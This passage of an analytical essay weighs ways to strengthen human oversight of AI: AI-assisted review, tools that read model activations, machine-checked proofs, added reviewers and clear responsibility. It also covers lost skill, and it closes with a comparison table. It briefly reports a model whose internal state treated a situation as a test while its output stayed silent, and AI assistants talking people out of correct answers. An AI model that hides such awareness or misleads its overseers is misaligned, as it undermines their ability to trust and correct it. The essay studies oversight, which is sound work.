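AI systems can both produce work and check it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they missed different ones. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This gap is worrying for AI oversight because a company's safety report could mislead by leaving out a failed test, though a person with a checklist might notice the omission.

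Running more tools probably also produces more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on 60 published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, so about one alarm in six was false. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. The researchers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, but the checker had marked only 62 of those as substantive, so someone still had to go through the whole list to find the rest.

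No plausible cognitive enhancement would let people review papers as fast as AI tools can. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes AAAI-26, a large AI conference where an AI system wrote all its reviews in less than 24 hours. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and organisers preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinions, not errors caught. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through the code, and one thought this was the only way they were better than some very good human reviewers.

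A randomised trial of an AI assistant designed for a Los Angeles court provides better evidence on what happens when people use such a tool. Companies that buy unpaid debts file as many as 30,000 requests a year there for default judgments, in which the court rules against someone who never responded. Court lawyers have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) introduces an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passage in the file that supports its recommendation. In the trial of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching through many pages.

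If "25.9% faster" means taking 25.9% less time, a reviewer with the assistant can check 35% more in a day. If the amount of AI work doubles every year, its growth would offset that gain in about five months, compared with 16 days for a 3% gain in speed. The highlighted passages probably explain part of the success, because a law student could look at the highlighted date and see whether the assistant was right. In the earlier experiments in which AI assistants talked people out of correct answers, participants often had no quick way to check what the assistant told them.

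This approach suits court files because the rules are fixed and the file usually contains the answer. A reviewer deciding whether a new training method is safe may have no document that contains the answer.

### Reading what a model does not write down

Some of what overseers need to know doesn't appear in a system's output. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that AI models do more and more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found, for example, that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even a cleverer reviewer won't find these unwritten steps by reading the written reasoning more carefully.

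*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can help people oversee AI. While a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe those numbers in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. AI agents using the tool also did better than agents using other methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

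The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description could include a false detail as long as the second copy recovers the numbers. Lindsey's team already bases monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reviewer can use them to decide where to look, but she still has to judge what she finds.

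### Proofs that a computer can check

Reviewers can avoid some hard judgements if a computer can check the work mechanically. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets mathematicians write a proof as code, and a program then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. This helps because no mathematician can personally verify every result that others rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck.

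AI has made such proofs much easier to write. A team of AI agents at Anthropic took a little under two weeks to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that promotes Lean among mathematicians, the code ran to 13 million lines. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it, and an IQ of 160 would not have made that practical. A large computer can check the proof without anybody reading it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that in November the Lean community announced its full confidence in the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can also verify their own papers this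 way. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

Somebody still has to check whether the computer proved the intended statement. Xena's post gives a line of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the computer will accept a correct proof of it.

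The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October show how much checking remains. About 45% came with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. Mathematicians can usually spot such a mismatch by reading the statement, but this is much harder when the statement depends on long definitions. The statement of one famous theorem, which classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the parts that matter.

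Proofs about software have the same limit. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs will finish without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one kind of computer. That rules out a common way for hackers to break in, but a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as paying every employee twice.

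*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the extreme case, a requirement defined so that every number satisfies it, which means a program can be proved to meet it whatever the program does. The software researcher Martin Kleppmann is more optimistic. In *Prediction* (2025), he says he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. He is right that the checker catches invalid proofs, but it can't catch a bad requirement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with those decisions, but the mismatched mathematics papers support their conclusion.

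In AI oversight, proofs can replace much of the reading but only a few kinds of judgement. An engineer can write "this program never reads outside its own memory" as a formal requirement, but nobody knows how to do that for "this system won't deceive its users". Proofs therefore can't yet settle the questions that worry safety researchers most.

### More reviewers and clearer responsibility

Employers can also hire more people and give them more time. Worledge and colleagues had research assistants review 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused. The assistants spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case, compared with the lawyers' four. Giving all 30,000 cases a year the extra ten minutes would take about 5,000 hours, or three more full-time lawyers. Making the existing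 lawyers 3% faster would instead add the equivalent of about seven seconds per case.

Hiring has limits too. If AI work doubles every year, the employer has to double the number of reviewers every year to keep up. Extra reviewers also don't help much if none of them understands the subject. Training can help with that, though learning enough statistics to judge an AI experiment takes much longer than the short course that improved forecasts.

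Automation could free engineers' time for review, but Chan and colleagues point out that companies might use that time to make AI more powerful. Managers would have to reserve it for review.

They would also have to decide who is responsible for the result. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software sends its error reports to six people. Each may assume that someone else has read them, and making all six more intelligent wouldn't correct that assumption. Making one person responsible for reading them might, with almost no effort. Chan and colleagues suggest, as feasible starting points, that AI companies track how they use AI in high-stakes decisions and list what their AI systems have permission to do. A company could then put a named person in charge of each permission. It is unknown how many more errors this would catch, and it would catch none if the named person had no authority to stop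 a release.

### What people may lose by relying on AI

Tools that help reviewers today could leave them less able to work without help later. This matters most when a tool is wrong or has the same blind spots as the system it is checking.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote programs with AI help and 26 without. The AI group scored higher on the programming, but two days later 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. This may be partly because the students without AI spent longer on their code, nearly twice as long on one task. Remembering code is also different from understanding it. Still, engineers who can't remember the code they submitted are in a poor position to explain why it failed.

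*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured how fast people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. In the third, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This 11% difference is nearly four times the 3% gain in speed assumed for a modest enhancement. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

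Experienced professionals may lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, an extra 3 IQ points went with about 1.14 times the odds of a correct answer when the AI was wrong. By that very rough standard, it would take about 7 IQ points to make up for the doctors' decline if it was due entirely to lost skill or attention.

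Lost skill could therefore outweigh the likely gains from a modest enhancement programme, but this is uncertain because there are few long studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that people in randomised experiments reliably do better while AI is helping them, but that researchers have rarely measured what large numbers of users learn.

Reviewers may also stop checking carefully because they so rarely find anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when that would be sensible. In its experiment, an AI reviewer checked drafts of company accounts. Looking up a line cost 3 minutes, checking everything cost 27 minutes, and an error that got through cost 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything therefore pays only if the share of drafts with an error is higher than:

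break-even error rate = 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%

The reviewer caught every planted error with nine lookups, but only 48% with three and 32% with one. As AI systems improve and their error rates fall below the break-even point, a company that counts only its ordinary costs will check less. That may be reasonable for accounts, but not where a single error could be a disaster. If an error wasted 10,000 hours instead of 10, full checks would be worthwhile even if only one draft in 20,000 contained a mistake. An exhausted or bored reviewer won't feel that difference in stakes, so her employer has to decide how thoroughly she checks.

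Using AI doesn't always erode skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that people who use AI to support their practice are more likely to qualify for these contests than people who use it to replace practice. The study can't prove this, because the programmers chose how to use AI. Employers could similarly test reviewers without AI from time to time, using work with known errors, to see who has kept the skill and to give reviewers feedback.

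### The options compared

The table compares enhancement with the alternatives. Entries marked (e) are estimates or judgements, and the rest come from studies or reported figures. The effects are measured on different tasks, so they show rough orders of magnitude rather than an exact ranking.

| Option | Effect on oversight | Delay | Cost | Certainty that it helps oversight | Benefits unrelated to AI |
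| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted review | 26% less time and 6% more accuracy on court files | Months (e) | Low per review (e) | Moderate, with a risk of lost skill (e) | Fewer wrongful court judgments (e) |
| Tools that read internal activity | Better results in test audits, but unknown in ordinary use | Already in use | Moderate (e) | Low to moderate (e) | Few (e) |
| Machine-checked proofs | Very large for what people can state formally, none for the rest (e) | Under two weeks for Fermat's Last Theorem | Falling fast (e) | High for the proof, lower for the statement (e) | Safer software and more reliable mathematics |
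| Twice as many reviewers | Up to twice as much work checked (e) | 6 to 15 months (e) | About $200,000 per reviewer a year (e) | High if they know the subject (e) | Few (e) |
| Short training in judgement | 6% to 11% more accurate forecasts | Less than an hour | Very low (e) | Moderate, since the test was on world politics (e) | Better decisions in other work (e) |
| Pay for correct answers, with feedback | 15 percentage points more accuracy when an AI assistant is wrong | Days (e) | Low where the answers are known (e) | Moderate (e) | Some (e) |
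| Clearer responsibility | Unknown | Weeks (e) | Very low (e) | Low to moderate (e) | Fewer neglected tasks (e) |
| Stimulants | 0 to 3 IQ points while they last, possibly a loss for the best reviewers | About 90 minutes | Low, plus side effects (e) | Low (e) | Few for healthy, rested people (e) |
| Extra year of school at 15 | About 3 percentage points when an AI assistant is wrong, for those who gain 3 IQ points (e) | 10 years | High (e) | Low (e) | Knowledge and higher earnings |
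| Iodine and lead removal | The same, for those who gain 3 IQ points (e) | 25 years | Low | Low for specialists, moderate for ordinary reviewers (e) | Very large |
| Strong amplification | Possibly large (e) | 35 years or more (e) | Very high (e) | Very low (e) | Uncertain (e) |

Most of the alternatives take effect within about a year, and several have larger measured effects than a gain of a few IQ points would. They can also be combined. An employer could give a trained reviewer an AI assistant, require proofs for the parts of the code that allow them, and make her responsible for the rest. A more able reviewer would probably get more out of each of these, which is a point in favor of enhancement. But iodine supplementation and lead removal still wouldn't help much as oversight policy, because the reviewers who need help in 2027 have already grown up.

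Programmes that improve nutrition and reduce lead exposure deserve funding even if they don't improve oversight, because their benefits for health and earnings justify the cost. Judging them by their effect on oversight could misdirect the money by favouring children who live near AI companies, where little lead remains, over children in poorer countries, who would gain the most.
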